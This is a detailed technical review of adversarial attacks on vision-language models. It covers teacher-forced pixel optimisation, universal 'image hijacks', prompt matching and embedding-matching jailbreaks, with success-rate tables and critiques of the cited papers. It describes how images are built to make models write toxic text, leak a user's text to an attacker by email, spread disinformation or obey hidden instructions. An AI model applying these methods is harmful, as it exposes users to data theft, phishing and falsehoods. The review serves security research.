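Taking the negative logarithm of the product gives the teacher-forced loss, which is the sum of −log p(t) over the target tokens t. Each term is a cross-entropy, −Σ q(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary. It measures how poorly the model's probabilities p match the desired probabilities q. Here q is 1 for the target token and 0 for every other token, so the cross-entropy reduces to −log p(t).

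Teacher forcing maximises the probability of the whole target, because that probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the target tokens before it. *Attention Hijacking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead describes teacher forcing as an efficient alternative to maximising that probability, which it calls too computationally demanding. The demanding task is to optimise a property, such as toxicity, of whatever the model writes. Teacher forcing doesn't attempt this, and it doesn't reward an equally harmful reply in different words.

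A single forward pass gives the probabilities for every position in the target. The attacker supplies the image, the prompt and the complete target together, and the model's prediction at each position depends only on what comes earlier. Its prediction after y₁ is therefore the same as if it had just written y₁ itself. One backward pass then gives the gradient for all the pixels.

### The same loss, but a different reply

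The loss does not fully determine what the model will write. Suppose an attacker has a photograph of a sunny beach and wants the model to answer a question about the weather with "Snow is falling". Treat each word as one token, and compare two altered versions of the photograph:

| Token | Image A: target | Image A: strongest rival | Image B: target | Image B: strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
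| Snow | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.366 | 0.30 |
| is | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.366 | 0.30 |
| falling | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.366 | 0.30 |

The joint probability of the target is about 0.049 for both images, and both losses are about 3.02. Under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable token, the replies differ. With image A, the model starts with the rival, perhaps "Sunny". The two probabilities of 0.99 have no effect because they apply only after "Snow". With image B, the model writes "Snow is falling" every time, since each target token is slightly more probable than its rival. If the software instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, each image produces the target in about 5% of replies.

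Image B's success depends on the probabilities of the rival tokens, and a rival at 0.40 would make it fail. Success is guaranteed once the summed loss falls below 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, because the joint probability is then above one half. Every factor in the product must then also be above one half, so no rival can be more probable than the target token at any position. This guarantee holds only if the model receives exactly the image and prompt used in the optimisation.

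The weak token does get the largest gradient. The gradient of each loss term with respect to the target token's raw score, from which the model computes the token's probability p, is p − 1. This is −0.95 for "Snow" in image A and −0.01 for each of the other words. An attack can still get stuck with a weak first token if no small change to the pixels raises its probability.

An average loss can hide this kind of failure. If a 30-token target has 29 tokens at a probability of 0.99 and one at 0.001, the average loss per token is only 0.24, but the model will almost certainly depart from the target at the weak token. *Corrupted but Correct* (Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap between teacher-forced loss and free generation on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, though some of its figures conflict.

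### Why the first few words can be enough

Carlini and colleagues targeted only the opening of the reply. They found that once a model began with harmful text, it usually continued that way without further control. This is plausible because the model predicts each token from all the earlier ones, including those it has generated. A reply that starts by agreeing to a request is more likely to fulfil it than to refuse.

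In one exception, from the text experiments, Vicuna opened with abuse and then wrote that it was joking and had been programmed to be polite. The automatic check counted this as a success because it searched only for the toxic phrase.

Rahmatullaev and colleagues tested more directly how much the opening matters. They placed a phrase of agreement at the start of the model's reply, without altering any image, and let the model continue. Separately, they optimised an image to make the model write nearly the same phrase. The figures are the percentages of replies that Llama Guard, a classifier, labelled unsafe.

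| Method | Phi-3.5-Vision | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | Qwen2-VL-2B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 18.5 |
| Phrase placed directly in the reply | 40.1 | 14.7 | 16.0 | 45.3 |
| Image optimised for the phrase | 20.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 43.2 |

The opening phrase alone made every model less safe. If the image only produced the phrase, its results should be about the same as those for the phrase alone, and on LLaVA they are. On Llama and Qwen the image was three times as effective as the phrase alone, which suggests that it also affected what the model wrote after the phrase. On Phi it was only half as effective. The paper's claim that its image consistently beats the simpler methods is therefore wrong for LLaVA and Phi, at least with a single target phrase.

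### Complete success, by a narrow measure

Carlini and colleagues started their image attacks from random noise, placed no effective limit on the change to the image, and stopped once the model wrote the toxic phrase. The attacks succeeded every time on all four model variants. The mean ℓ2 change was 0.86 for LLaVA, 2.51 and 2.71 for two versions of MiniGPT-4, and 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter.

The paper calls LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the others, but these means differ by a factor of between about 3 and 4.5. Developers trained one MiniGPT-4 version with instructions and the other with human feedback. The second needed a slightly larger change on average, but the spread was ±1.45 for the first and ±2.12 for the second, so the results don't show that human feedback made the model harder to attack.

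All these changes are small. An ℓ2 change of 0.86, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224-pixel image, is about 0.6/255 per value. This is not much more than the error from rounding each value to a whole number on the 0–255 scale, so some of the images might have stopped working as attacks once saved to an ordinary file.

The results support the claim that safety training had not removed the unwanted behaviour. Vicuna had resisted nearly all the text attacks, yet LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, both built on Vicuna, wrote the toxic phrase whenever the attackers could adjust an image. But making a model write a short phrase is easier than making it complete a harmful task, and the paper gives only examples of the latter. The difference between LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 also suggests that the parts around the language model affect how much the pixels must change, although it could also reflect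 training, since LLaVA's developers had trained Vicuna further while MiniGPT-4's had left it frozen.

### Instructions carried by pictures and sounds

If the language model is the vulnerable part, other continuous inputs should work as well as images. In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) attacked LLaVA through images and PandaGPT through both images and recordings. In their scenario, the victim is a user who receives a picture or recording from someone else and asks the model about it. The attacker can't know the exact question, so the attacker optimises the input for questions the user might plausibly ask.

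The simpler of the two attacks uses a teacher-forced loss to make the model reply with the attacker's message. The other, dialogue poisoning, makes the model say in its first reply that it will follow some instruction, such as talking like a pirate. Because a chatbot resends the whole conversation to the model with each new question, the instruction reaches the model as ordinary text from the second question onwards, and the image needs to control only the first reply. The attack's weakness is that the user can read the instruction in that reply.

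The authors had tried two easier methods. Writing the instruction visibly in the image did not work on these models. Matching the image's embedding to the instruction's also failed, which they attribute to the modality gap, the separation between the regions that image and text embeddings occupy. Teacher forcing doesn't require the two embeddings to be similar, because it scores an image only by the model's reply.

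PandaGPT's encoder represents an entire picture or recording as one vector, the size of a single text token's embedding. By changing that vector, the attackers made the model write a whole phishing message. This suggests that very little continuous input is enough to make a language model go badly wrong. However, the paper on these attacks contains only a few demonstrations, reports no success rates, and sets no limit on how much the attackers changed the input.

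### One image for many questions

An attacker who plants an image for other people to use needs it to work whatever they ask. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Image Hijacks*, developed a method for this called Behaviour Matching. The attacker defines a behaviour B that assigns a desired reply B(c) to every context c, meaning every text the user might enter. They then add up the teacher-forced losses over a large set C of contexts:

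minimise over x:  Σ L(x, c, B(c)),  for all c in C

B(c) is the same for every question if the behaviour is "always answer 'blue bicycle'", but it varies with the question if the behaviour is "repeat the question in capital letters", and the image then has to make the model copy from the text. In both cases, a change to the image that helps with one question and harms the others raises the total loss, so the optimisation favours changes that work for most questions. This produces a universal image, an adversarial image that works with many different prompts.

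Bailey and colleagues tested the method on a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. For the first two of the following attacks, they optimised each image over 52,000 ordinary instructions and tested it on 1,000 others:

- The specific-string attack makes the model answer every question with the same sentence, which directs the user to a website.
- The leak-context attack makes the model write a command that would email the user's own text to the attacker.
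- The jailbreak makes the model begin its answer to a harmful request by agreeing.
- The disinformation attack makes the model answer as if the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome.

They ran the attacks with no limit on the changes to the image, within an ℓ∞ budget, and with all changes confined to a square patch. The patch either stayed in one place, as it might on a web page the attacker partly controls, or moved to a random position each time. The table gives success rates in percent. A dash marks a test they did not run.

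| Constraint | Specific string | Leak context | Jailbreak | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| ε = 2/255 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| ε = 4/255 | 94 | 80 | 76 | 0 |
| ε = 8/255 | 99 | 73 | 92 | 5 |
| ε = 16/255 | 99 | 90 | 92 | 10 |
| ε = 32/255 | 100 | 96 | 90 | 40 |
| No limit | 100 | 100 | 64 | 85 |
| Fixed patch, 60 pixels wide | 95 | 4 | – | – |
| Fixed patch, 100 pixels wide | 100 | 92 | – | – |
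| Moving patch, 160 pixels wide | 98 | 0 | – | – |
| Moving patch, 200 pixels wide | 99 | 36 | – | – |
| Optimised text (GCG), no image | 13.5 | 0 | 82 | – |

The specific-string attack succeeded only if the whole reply matched the target exactly, and the leak-context attack only if the model produced a valid command containing the user's text. Success rates of 94% and 80% at 4/255 therefore show that very small pixel changes can precisely control this model's output. The drop to zero at 2/255 is harder to interpret, since a better optimiser might have succeeded there.

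Making the model copy the user's text was harder than making it repeat a fixed sentence. A patch 60 pixels wide in a fixed position, covering 7% of the image, made the model produce the sentence in 95% of cases but leak the user's text in only 4%. A moving patch had to cover about half of the image to produce the sentence reliably, and even at 200 pixels wide it leaked the user's text in only 36% of cases. Some of the moving patches came to contain recognisable objects and lettering. These attacks also survived noise and heavy JPEG compression better than the others, perhaps because large features do not depend on exact pixel values.

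The jailbreak worked less well with no limit on the pixel changes than with a limit of 4/255. After inspecting the failures, Bailey and colleagues suspected that the image had fitted the target openings too closely, so the model produced the expected first words without answering the request.

### Copying the effect of a prompt

For the disinformation attack, the authors would have needed thousands of example answers consistent with a Roman Eiffel Tower. It is much easier to write one prompt telling the model that the tower has moved. Prompt Matching, a form of Behaviour Matching, uses such a prompt p to produce the targets automatically. The attacker runs the model on an ordinary image I with p in front of each user question c, and then optimises another image x so that the model behaves the same way without the prompt:

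M(x, c) ≈ M(I, p + c),  for all c in C

M stands for the model's output probabilities at each position, not just the text it writes. The probabilities are needed because most questions have nothing to do with the Eiffel Tower. For example, the model answers "Washington" when asked for the capital of the United States, with or without the prompt p, so the written answer contains no information about p. But p may still shift the probabilities, say by lowering "Washington" from 0.970 to 0.960 and raising "Rome" from 0.0001 to 0.002. The attacker can then see from the twentyfold rise for "Rome" one effect of p that the image must reproduce.

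In the cross-entropy formula, q is now the full set of probabilities that the model produces when given the prompt. The loss is lowest when the image makes p(v) equal to q(v) for every token in the vocabulary, so each position provides tens of thousands of target values. Bailey and colleagues compare this to distillation, which trains one network to imitate another and where full probabilities also provide more information per example than single correct answers.

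The attack did more than make the model repeat the prompt. When asked which river runs beside the Eiffel Tower, the model named the Tiber. But the 85% success rate required unlimited pixel changes and is based on only 20 questions. When changes were limited to 16/255, the model gave the desired answer to two of them. The paper reports success rates above 80% for all four attacks and says they need only small changes to an image, but the disinformation attack did not achieve both at once.

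Some of the training questions were related to the prompt. The authors combined the 52,000 ordinary instructions with 30,000 requests to repeat the previous sentence. When p comes before such a request, the model is being asked to write out the false claim, which gives the image a much stronger signal than a question about Washington. The 85% reflects both the full probabilities and these requests.

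### What became of the prediction about text

Carlini and colleagues conjectured at the end of their paper that a better text attack might make an aligned language model produce harmful output. Image attacks had shown that some input vectors produce such output, and the text attacks available then were missing solutions known to exist. In the abstract, they go further and suggest that text attacks may achieve the same level of control as image attacks.

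The first version soon proved right. Without an image, GCG, the gradient-guided text search published later in 2023, succeeded on 82% of the harmful requests in Bailey and colleagues' test. Their unconstrained image succeeded on 64%, and their best image on 92%.

The stronger version had not come true by 2024. GCG produced the exact target sentence in only 13.5% of cases and never leaked the user's text correctly. The 13.5% figure understates GCG's control, because most replies contained the sentence followed by a few unwanted tokens. The leak attempts were much further off, often producing parts of the command but failing to fill in the user's text.

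The comparison also seems to have favoured the image. Bailey and colleagues gave GCG 32 tokens, which they say is the number LLaVA makes from one image. But LLaVA's linear projection keeps one token per patch, and the patch sizes they report imply an image 224 pixels wide. The encoder's 14-pixel patches would turn that image into 256 tokens, so the text attack probably had only an eighth as many positions as the image attack.

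In a 2026 experiment, Wang, Liu and colleagues optimised continuous vectors in the language model's text input space, without requiring them to match real words, and added them to a question. Even with a plain teacher-forced loss, the model gave the chosen reply in all tests on the original question and in 91.0% of tests on unrelated ones. This isn't a practical text attack, because nobody can type such vectors into a chatbot. But it works without altering any pixels, which supports Carlini and colleagues' claim that text is hard to attack largely because suitable words are hard to find.

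### Control over newer models

By 2025, attackers could make several newer models write whole sentences of their choice. *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average success rate of about 90% on LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL, with 500 combinations of image, prompt and target tested on each model. However, the results for Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL are identical on four of the five prompts, which may be a transcription error.

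The VMA method minimises the usual loss but replaces PGD with an optimiser that keeps track of earlier gradients. The VMA paper says that PGD failed to control LLaVA's output precisely, whereas *Attention Hijacking* reports that PGD produced the exact target in 69.2% of tests on LLaVA-1.5. The two papers used different targets and test conditions, but their disagreement suggests that an attack may fail more because of the optimiser than because of the model.

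The 2026 paper also shows how fragile this control can be. It optimised each image for one question, then tested it with rewordings of that question and with unrelated questions. It allowed changes of up to 16/255 and counted only exact matches with the target. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Loss | Same question | Reworded question | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | teacher-forced only | 69.2 | 52.0 | 23.8 |
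| LLaVA-1.5-7B | with attention term | 98.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | teacher-forced only | 92.8 | 34.1 | 3.5 |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | with attention term | 97.8 | 97.1 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | teacher-forced only | 26.8 | 12.2 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | with attention term | 88.0 | 79.0 | 66.2 |

Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes when the language model computes the next one. In successful attacks on InternVL-2.5, some parts of the language model gave more weight to image tokens than to text tokens while writing the reply. When a new question broke this pattern, the attack failed. The authors therefore added the attention term, a penalty that applies whenever the image tokens' average weight isn't sufficiently above that of the text tokens.

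The full method includes other improvements, but the attention penalty accounted for most of the gain on InternVL-2.5. With one target sentence, removing the penalty reduced success on unrelated questions from 99.6% to 14.0%. This is good evidence that the penalty helps an image work with new questions, but weaker evidence that attention explains the original failures, because penalising so many parts of the model could change other things too.

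Bailey and colleagues reached 99% on new questions in 2024 without an attention term, by optimising over thousands of questions. Rahmatullaev and colleagues used the same approach with fewer questions, drawing one at random at each step from 100 safe and 50 harmful ones. They added ε·tanh(z) to each pixel value and optimised z. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, no value can change by more than ε, so PGD's projection step is unnecessary. To allow for rounding in saved files, they added random noise of about the same size as the rounding error. They also optimised on several models together to test whether the image would work on another.

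Their highest result, 93.4% unsafe replies on Phi-3.5-Vision with varied target phrases, depends heavily on the judge. Llama Guard judged each reply without the question. On a separate set of attacks, it rated 16.1% of Phi's replies unsafe, compared with 3.8% for the benchmark's own panel of judges. For LLaVA it undercounted, rating 28.9% unsafe compared with the panel's 38.4%. The large increase on Phi is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

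The models in these experiments have at most 13 billion parameters, and the newest in the table, Qwen2.5-VL, dates from early 2025. The results show that teacher forcing still works on small open models released after the original attacks. None of the experiments included the leading models of 2026, so they don't show how much harder it would be to control larger models with more safety training.

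### A changed answer is not a chosen answer

Evidence that a model's answers changed is not enough to show that an attacker can steer it. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) measured changed answers and steering separately. They used Rahmatullaev and colleagues' method to make images for seven target phrases, such as an invitation to visit a website. A second network then turned each image into faint noise, which they could add to an ordinary photograph or screenshot within a budget of 16/255.

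Of 6,615 replies, 66.4% differed noticeably from the reply to the unaltered picture. Nearly every reply changed on three of the four models, but none did on BLIP-2. Only 0.76% of all replies contained anything related to the target, and two contained the target itself.

This tests Rahmatullaev and colleagues' attack only indirectly, because the second network replaced the pixels they had optimised. That network computes its noise from the image's CLIP embedding, without using the target phrase or any gradient from the language model. The noise still disrupted most answers, but it almost never produced the intended words.

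## Embedding matching with harmless-looking images: the view that the encoder is the weak part

Shayegani and colleagues built their attack on the fact that a language model receives only the encoder's vectors, not the image. If photographs of a beach and a bicycle produced identical vectors, the language model would process them identically. An attacker could then use an image that looks like a beach to people but that the model processes as a bicycle.

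On this view, the encoder is the weak part because it can give nearly the same output for two images that look nothing alike. Further training of the language model alone could not help it tell the two apart, although the model could learn to refuse a forbidden subject whichever image was used to convey it.

The argument holds exactly only if the language model receives identical input for both pictures. CLIP condenses each picture into one summary vector to compare it with captions, but LLaVA's language model receives a separate vector for each patch. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values and the summary has fewer than a thousand, so many pictures must have nearly the same summary. LLaVA's encoder, however, produces 256 patch vectors of 1,024 numbers each, or 262,144 numbers in total, more than the picture itself contains. Two different pictures with identical patch vectors may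 therefore not exist, and only experiments can show how closely an attacker can match them.

### Moving an image to a chosen embedding

The attacker minimises ‖E(x) − h‖₂, the distance between the altered image's embedding and the target embedding h. Half the square of this distance has its minimum at the same place and a simpler gradient:

∇L(x) = Jᵀ (E(x) − h)

J is a table that gives, for each embedding entry and pixel value, how fast the entry changes as the pixel value rises. The encoder's weights determine J, and nothing in the formula depends on the language model.

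Shayegani and colleagues usually needed 10 to 15 minutes per image on a modest graphics card rented through Google Colab. They describe the resulting embeddings as extremely close to the target and often perfectly aligned, but the optimisation stopped at a distance of about 0.3. If the embeddings had length 1, this distance would correspond to a cosine similarity of about 0.955.

A small linear encoder shows why the pixels may need to change so little. Suppose it turns eight pixel values into two numbers:

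E₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆ + x₇ + x₈
E₂ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − x₅ − x₆ − x₇ − x₈

Every weight is +1 or −1. The two rows of weights are also orthogonal, meaning that the products of matching weights add up to zero, so the attacker can change one output without disturbing the other. To move the embedding by (2, −1), the attacker raises each of the first four values by a and each of the last four by b, where

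4a + 4b = 2 and 4a − 4b = −1

The solution is a = 1/8 and b = 3/8. No pixel needs to change by more than 3/8, but a smaller limit would not work because the last four changes must average 3/8. A change of 3/8 of the full brightness range would be obvious.

With 800 pixels split in the same way, the equations become 400a + 400b = 2 and 400a − 400b = −1. The changes shrink to 1/800 and 3/800. The larger is 0.00375, less than one grey level (1/255, or about 0.0039). An ordinary image file cannot store a fraction of a grey level, but the attacker can instead raise only some of the pixels by one full level. Raising 128 of the first 400 and 382 of the last 400 moves the embedding by (2, −0.996).

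The earlier linear score showed that many tiny changes can push one number a long way. Here they bring the encoder's whole output to a point the attacker chose, but only under assumptions that favour the attacker. The encoder is linear, its rows are orthogonal, and every pixel has room to rise. It has two outputs, whereas real encoders have hundreds or thousands, which must all reach their targets together. The weights also stay at ±1 as the picture grows. If they shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pixels, the hundredfold larger picture would have weights of ±0.1 and would need a change of 0.0375, or nearly 10/255, instead of less than one grey level.

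### An innocuous question about a picture

The attack splits a request between a vague text question and a picture that supplies its subject. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a sunset so that its embedding matches that of a loaf of bread, then asks, "How do I make the thing in this picture?" The question does not mention bread, and a person sees only a sunset, but the model should answer with a bread recipe.

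Shayegani and colleagues first tried the matching step on harmless subjects. They optimised an image to match a photograph of a man riding a bicycle, then asked LLaVA about the optimised image. LLaVA described the rider in detail, and an image generator given this description produced a similar scene. They did the same with a photograph of a woman cooking.

For a jailbreak, the subject is something the model would refuse to discuss if the user named it. The authors reason that developers have mostly taught these models to refuse text, so a forbidden subject conveyed through the picture can avoid a refusal. They call the attack compositional because one picture works with many questions, and one question with many pictures, without new optimisation. Behaviour Matching also produces images that work with many questions, but the attacker has to optimise over a large set of questions.

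The main experiment compared four kinds of target: a text embedded by CLIP's text encoder, a picture of written words, a picture of objects, and a picture with both words and objects. The authors chose eight scenarios from OpenAI's list of prohibited uses, and made eight images and wrote two general questions for each. They ran each image with each of its scenario's questions 25 times on each of two models, for a total of 6,400 queries. The table gives the average success rates in percent.

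| Target of the match | LLaVA | LLaMA-Adapter V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Picture of written words | 84.9 | 60.4 |
| Picture of objects | 84.9 | 60.8 |
| Picture of words and objects | 87.0 | 63.3 |

If each target had the same number of images, each percentage is based on 800 replies but only 16 images. One or two unusual images could then account for a two-point gap, so the ranking of the three picture targets is uncertain. The difference between text and picture targets is much too large to be explained this way.

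According to the main text, three volunteers judged the replies without seeing the images or questions, and they agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). But according to an appendix, the authors did all the labelling by hand. This discrepancy matters because authors who know what they hope to find are less independent judges. Automatic toxicity classifiers did give the same broad result on LLaMA-Adapter V2, with very low scores for the text targets and much higher scores for all three kinds of picture.

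The lower attack success rates on LLaMA-Adapter V2 don't show that it is safer. Shayegani and colleagues point out that its image understanding is weaker than LLaVA's, so it may have failed to recognise the subject.

They did not report how often the models complied when shown the original, undisguised target pictures. If those pictures succeeded about 87% of the time on LLaVA, the encoder would have provided the disguise, but the compliance would have come entirely from the language model. If they succeeded much less often, something about the optimised images would be helping the attack.

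### Subjects carry over better than commands

In a second set of experiments, the victim was an ordinary user who asked for a cover letter, a message about groceries or an email requesting a day off, with an attacker's picture in the conversation. An attack succeeded if the picture's hidden subject appeared in the model's text. On average, attacks succeeded in 75% to 81% of attempts on LLaVA and 36% to 42% on LLaMA-Adapter V2, depending on the kind of target picture.

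Hidden commands worked less reliably. The authors matched images to a picture of a written instruction, such as one to speak like a pirate, and asked the model to read the text in the image. At the higher of two randomness settings, LLaVA obeyed the pirate instruction in 12% of attempts and LLaMA-Adapter V2 never did. At the lower setting, the rates were 62% and 8%.

Shayegani and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. CLIP learned mostly from pictures of things, so "bike" affects its embeddings strongly and "write" or "say" only weakly. Developers also train vision-language models to describe pictures rather than follow instructions in them. Even when they showed a model the undisguised picture of an instruction, it tended to read the words correctly without following them. An image that matched that picture's embedding perfectly would have done no better, so part of the failure lay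 outside the encoder.

### Text targets and the modality gap

Matching an image to a text almost never produced a jailbreak, although CLIP represents texts and images in the same space. Shayegani and colleagues blame the modality gap, which Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, defined as the difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding:

Δ = mean of image embeddings − mean of text embeddings

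For 5,000 captioned pictures in CLIP, the length of Δ was 0.82. CLIP scales every embedding to length 1, so two embeddings can be at most 2 apart.

Liang and colleagues traced the gap to two causes. First, a neural network tends to place all its outputs in a narrow cone, even before training and even when the inputs are random noise. Two encoders with different random starting weights begin in different cones. Second, contrastive training, the method used for CLIP, does not bring the cones together. It rewards the model for giving a picture a higher similarity to its own caption than to other captions, which the model can do without placing the picture and its caption close together.

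Contrastive training requires little closeness between a picture and its caption. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on one version of CLIP, the average cosine similarity was 0.313 between a sentence and a picture generated to illustrate it, and 0.142 between a sentence and an unrelated picture. The training divides similarities by a temperature, 1/100 in the trained CLIP, and then exponentiates them, so the right caption gets about e¹⁷·¹, or 27 million, times the weight of a wrong one. Against a thousand wrong captions, the model would give the right one a probability of more than 99.99%, even though picture and caption are far apart.

 

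Researchers still disagree about what causes the modality gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes it to contrastive training itself, because the gap still appeared in a simulation that removed the other suspected causes, and proposes calling it the "contrastive gap". *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists further candidates, including mismatched training pairs, too little training, and captions that leave out much of what a picture shows. According to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), CLIP-type models often still have a pronounced gap.

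An attacker can still move an image towards a text despite the gap. With pixel changes of at most 8/255, Zhao and colleagues raised the similarity between an image and an unrelated sentence to 0.570 on the same version of CLIP, compared with 0.313 for a genuine illustration. Matching the image to the generated illustration instead worked much less well by CLIP's measure: the image's similarity to the sentence reached only 0.302.

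The order reversed when Zhao and colleagues gave the images to complete vision-language models. They asked each model what the image contained and measured how similar its answer was to the target sentence.

| Model | Unaltered image | Image matched to text | Image matched to picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 |
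| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 |

Picture targets did better on all six models, which agrees with the results of Shayegani and colleagues. (BLIP and BLIP-2 have identical text-matching scores for every evaluation encoder, so one row may be a copying error.) But on LLaVA even the picture target raised the score by only 0.012. Zhao and colleagues kept the changes within 8/255 and optimised on separate encoders, not on the attacked models. Their test was therefore much harder than one where the attacker has a copy of the right encoder and no limit on the changes.

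Shayegani and colleagues speculate that an image matched to a text ends up far from real pictures in embedding space, so the language model receives vectors unlike any in its training data. Another possible explanation is that a text has no patches, so an image can match it only in CLIP's summary vector, and the patch vectors that LLaVA reads may still describe the original picture. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

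### Two different gaps

Bailey and colleagues also report that matching a prompt's embedding failed, so they copied the prompt's effect on the model's output instead. They base this on their own informal experiment and an earlier failed attempt by Bagdasaryan and colleagues. Both papers cite the modality gap, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe a different obstacle from the one Liang and colleagues measured.

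Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried to match an image to the language model's token embeddings, but concluded that no image would produce an embedding close to the prompt's. Unlike CLIP's image and text encoders, which were trained together, the language model and the image encoder were trained separately. The embeddings could also differ in size, since PandaGPT's encoder gives one vector per image while a prompt has one per token. Even a successful match would have replaced the image's content with the prompt, so the model could not have discussed the image with the user.

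These failures therefore support only the conclusion that an attacker can't easily make an image pass for a typed instruction. They provide little evidence about whether an image can match a text in CLIP's shared space, where Zhao and colleagues had some success.

### A matched embedding is not a changed answer

In *Unaligning Everything*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) report that they could match any text to any image. They worked mainly with ImageBind, a model that places images, texts and sounds in one embedding space, and minimised the distance between an image's embedding and that of a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. They report success for all 992 phrases, which seems to contradict the failure rate of more than 99% in *Jailbreak in Pieces*.

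The two experiments counted different things as success. Salman and colleagues asked ImageBind to classify the altered image by choosing among a set of texts. ImageBind gives each text tᵢ a probability proportional to

exp( E(x) · T(tᵢ) )

where T is the text encoder. The attack had just moved E(x) close to T of the chosen phrase, so a high score for that phrase was almost the direct result of the optimisation. No language model wrote an answer. The result shows that the gap does not prevent a match, but not that a vision-language model would act on it.

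Zhang, Jha and colleagues had already made this objection to Zhao and colleagues in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023). They argued that a close match between embeddings proves little until a system that uses the embedding produces the attacker's result. They matched images and sounds to inputs of other kinds and tested several such systems. In one example, they matched a Magritte painting of an apple to a sentence about how visible things hide others, and the systems that generated text and pictures from the embedding responded to the sentence.

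So a text target can affect generated text, at least in some systems. Zhang and colleagues give PandaGPT as an example of a text generator built on such embeddings. It takes as input ImageBind's single vector for the whole picture, which is the vector the attack matches, while LLaVA takes patch vectors. Text targets may therefore have failed on LLaVA partly because the attack matched the wrong vectors, but a few examples on a different kind of model can't establish this.

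### Encoder-only attacks on newer models

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, by Zini, Addad and Kapusta, applies embedding matching to four open models released well after the original attacks. The authors paired 1,000 photographs at random with 1,000 others and altered the first photograph in each pair until its embedding approached its partner's. Each model then described the altered photograph in one sentence, and a small language model judged whether the description fitted the partner. In a separate, untargeted attack, they moved the embedding away from the original in any direction and counted a success if the description no longer matched the original photograph. The figures are percentages, averaged over four runs.

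| Model | Targeted, 13/255 | Targeted, 26/255 | Targeted, 51/255 | Untargeted, all budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2 | 20.9 | 25.0 | 93.7–97.7 |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 99.8 |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4 | 27.7 | 29.5 | 99.4–99.8 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 93.0–97.1 |

It was easy to make a model misdescribe a picture, but not to make it describe a particular other picture. Liu and Lao found a similar difference with *VisInject*. The untargeted figures would be more informative if compared with results for random noise of the same size, especially at 51/255, where noise alone might make some descriptions wrong.

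The low targeted rates don't refute the argument that equal embeddings lead to equal answers. On Phi-3.5-Vision, the optimiser may never have brought the embeddings close together, or it may have matched a layer that doesn't contain everything the language model receives. The authors note that models expose different layers and that they had to adapt the attack to each one. Without figures for the final distances, the cause is unknown. In either case, access to the encoder did not guarantee control over the answer.

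The attack needs little computing power because the encoder is a small part of the model, from 1.6% of the parameters in FastVLM to 18% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Leaving out the language model reduced memory use from nearly half of a large graphics card's memory to about 15%. Making an encoder-only image for Qwen2.5-VL-3B took about 100 seconds, but most of these images failed. A successful image would take about 18 minutes on average at a success rate of 9.2%, and about 7 minutes at 25%.

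All these attacks tried to make the model give a wrong description, such as describing an ambulance instead of a tank. None tested whether a model would comply with a forbidden request, so the paper updates the matching step of *Jailbreak in Pieces* but not the jailbreak.

### How harmless do the images look?

Shayegani and colleagues describe their images as benign-looking, but they enforced no limit on the changes and did not measure how visible they were. Their raters judged the models' replies, not the images. Shayegani and colleagues also say that an optimised image bears no resemblance to its target, but this could be true of coloured static too, so it is a weaker claim than saying the image looks like an ordinary photograph. Zhang and colleagues describe the changes in an earlier attack on CLIP's image embeddings, probably this one, as very large and visible.

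*Breaking the weakest link* calls its changes imperceptible, also without measuring them. Its smallest budget, 13/255, is larger than the 8/255 that Zhao and colleagues chose to keep their changes hard to see. Its largest budget allows a pixel to change by a fifth of the full range.

Zhao and colleagues measured image quality at budgets from 2/255 to 64/255. They used LPIPS, a score that estimates how different two pictures look by comparing a neural network's internal responses to them. Beyond a certain point, larger budgets kept degrading the picture but made the attack only slightly more effective.

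Salman and colleagues give the most detailed figures. The average peak signal-to-noise ratio between original and altered images was 43 to 47 decibels, or a typical change of one or two grey levels per value. The largest change to any value in an image averaged about 23/255 for one-token phrases and 8/255 for three-token phrases. Structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, was about 0.98.

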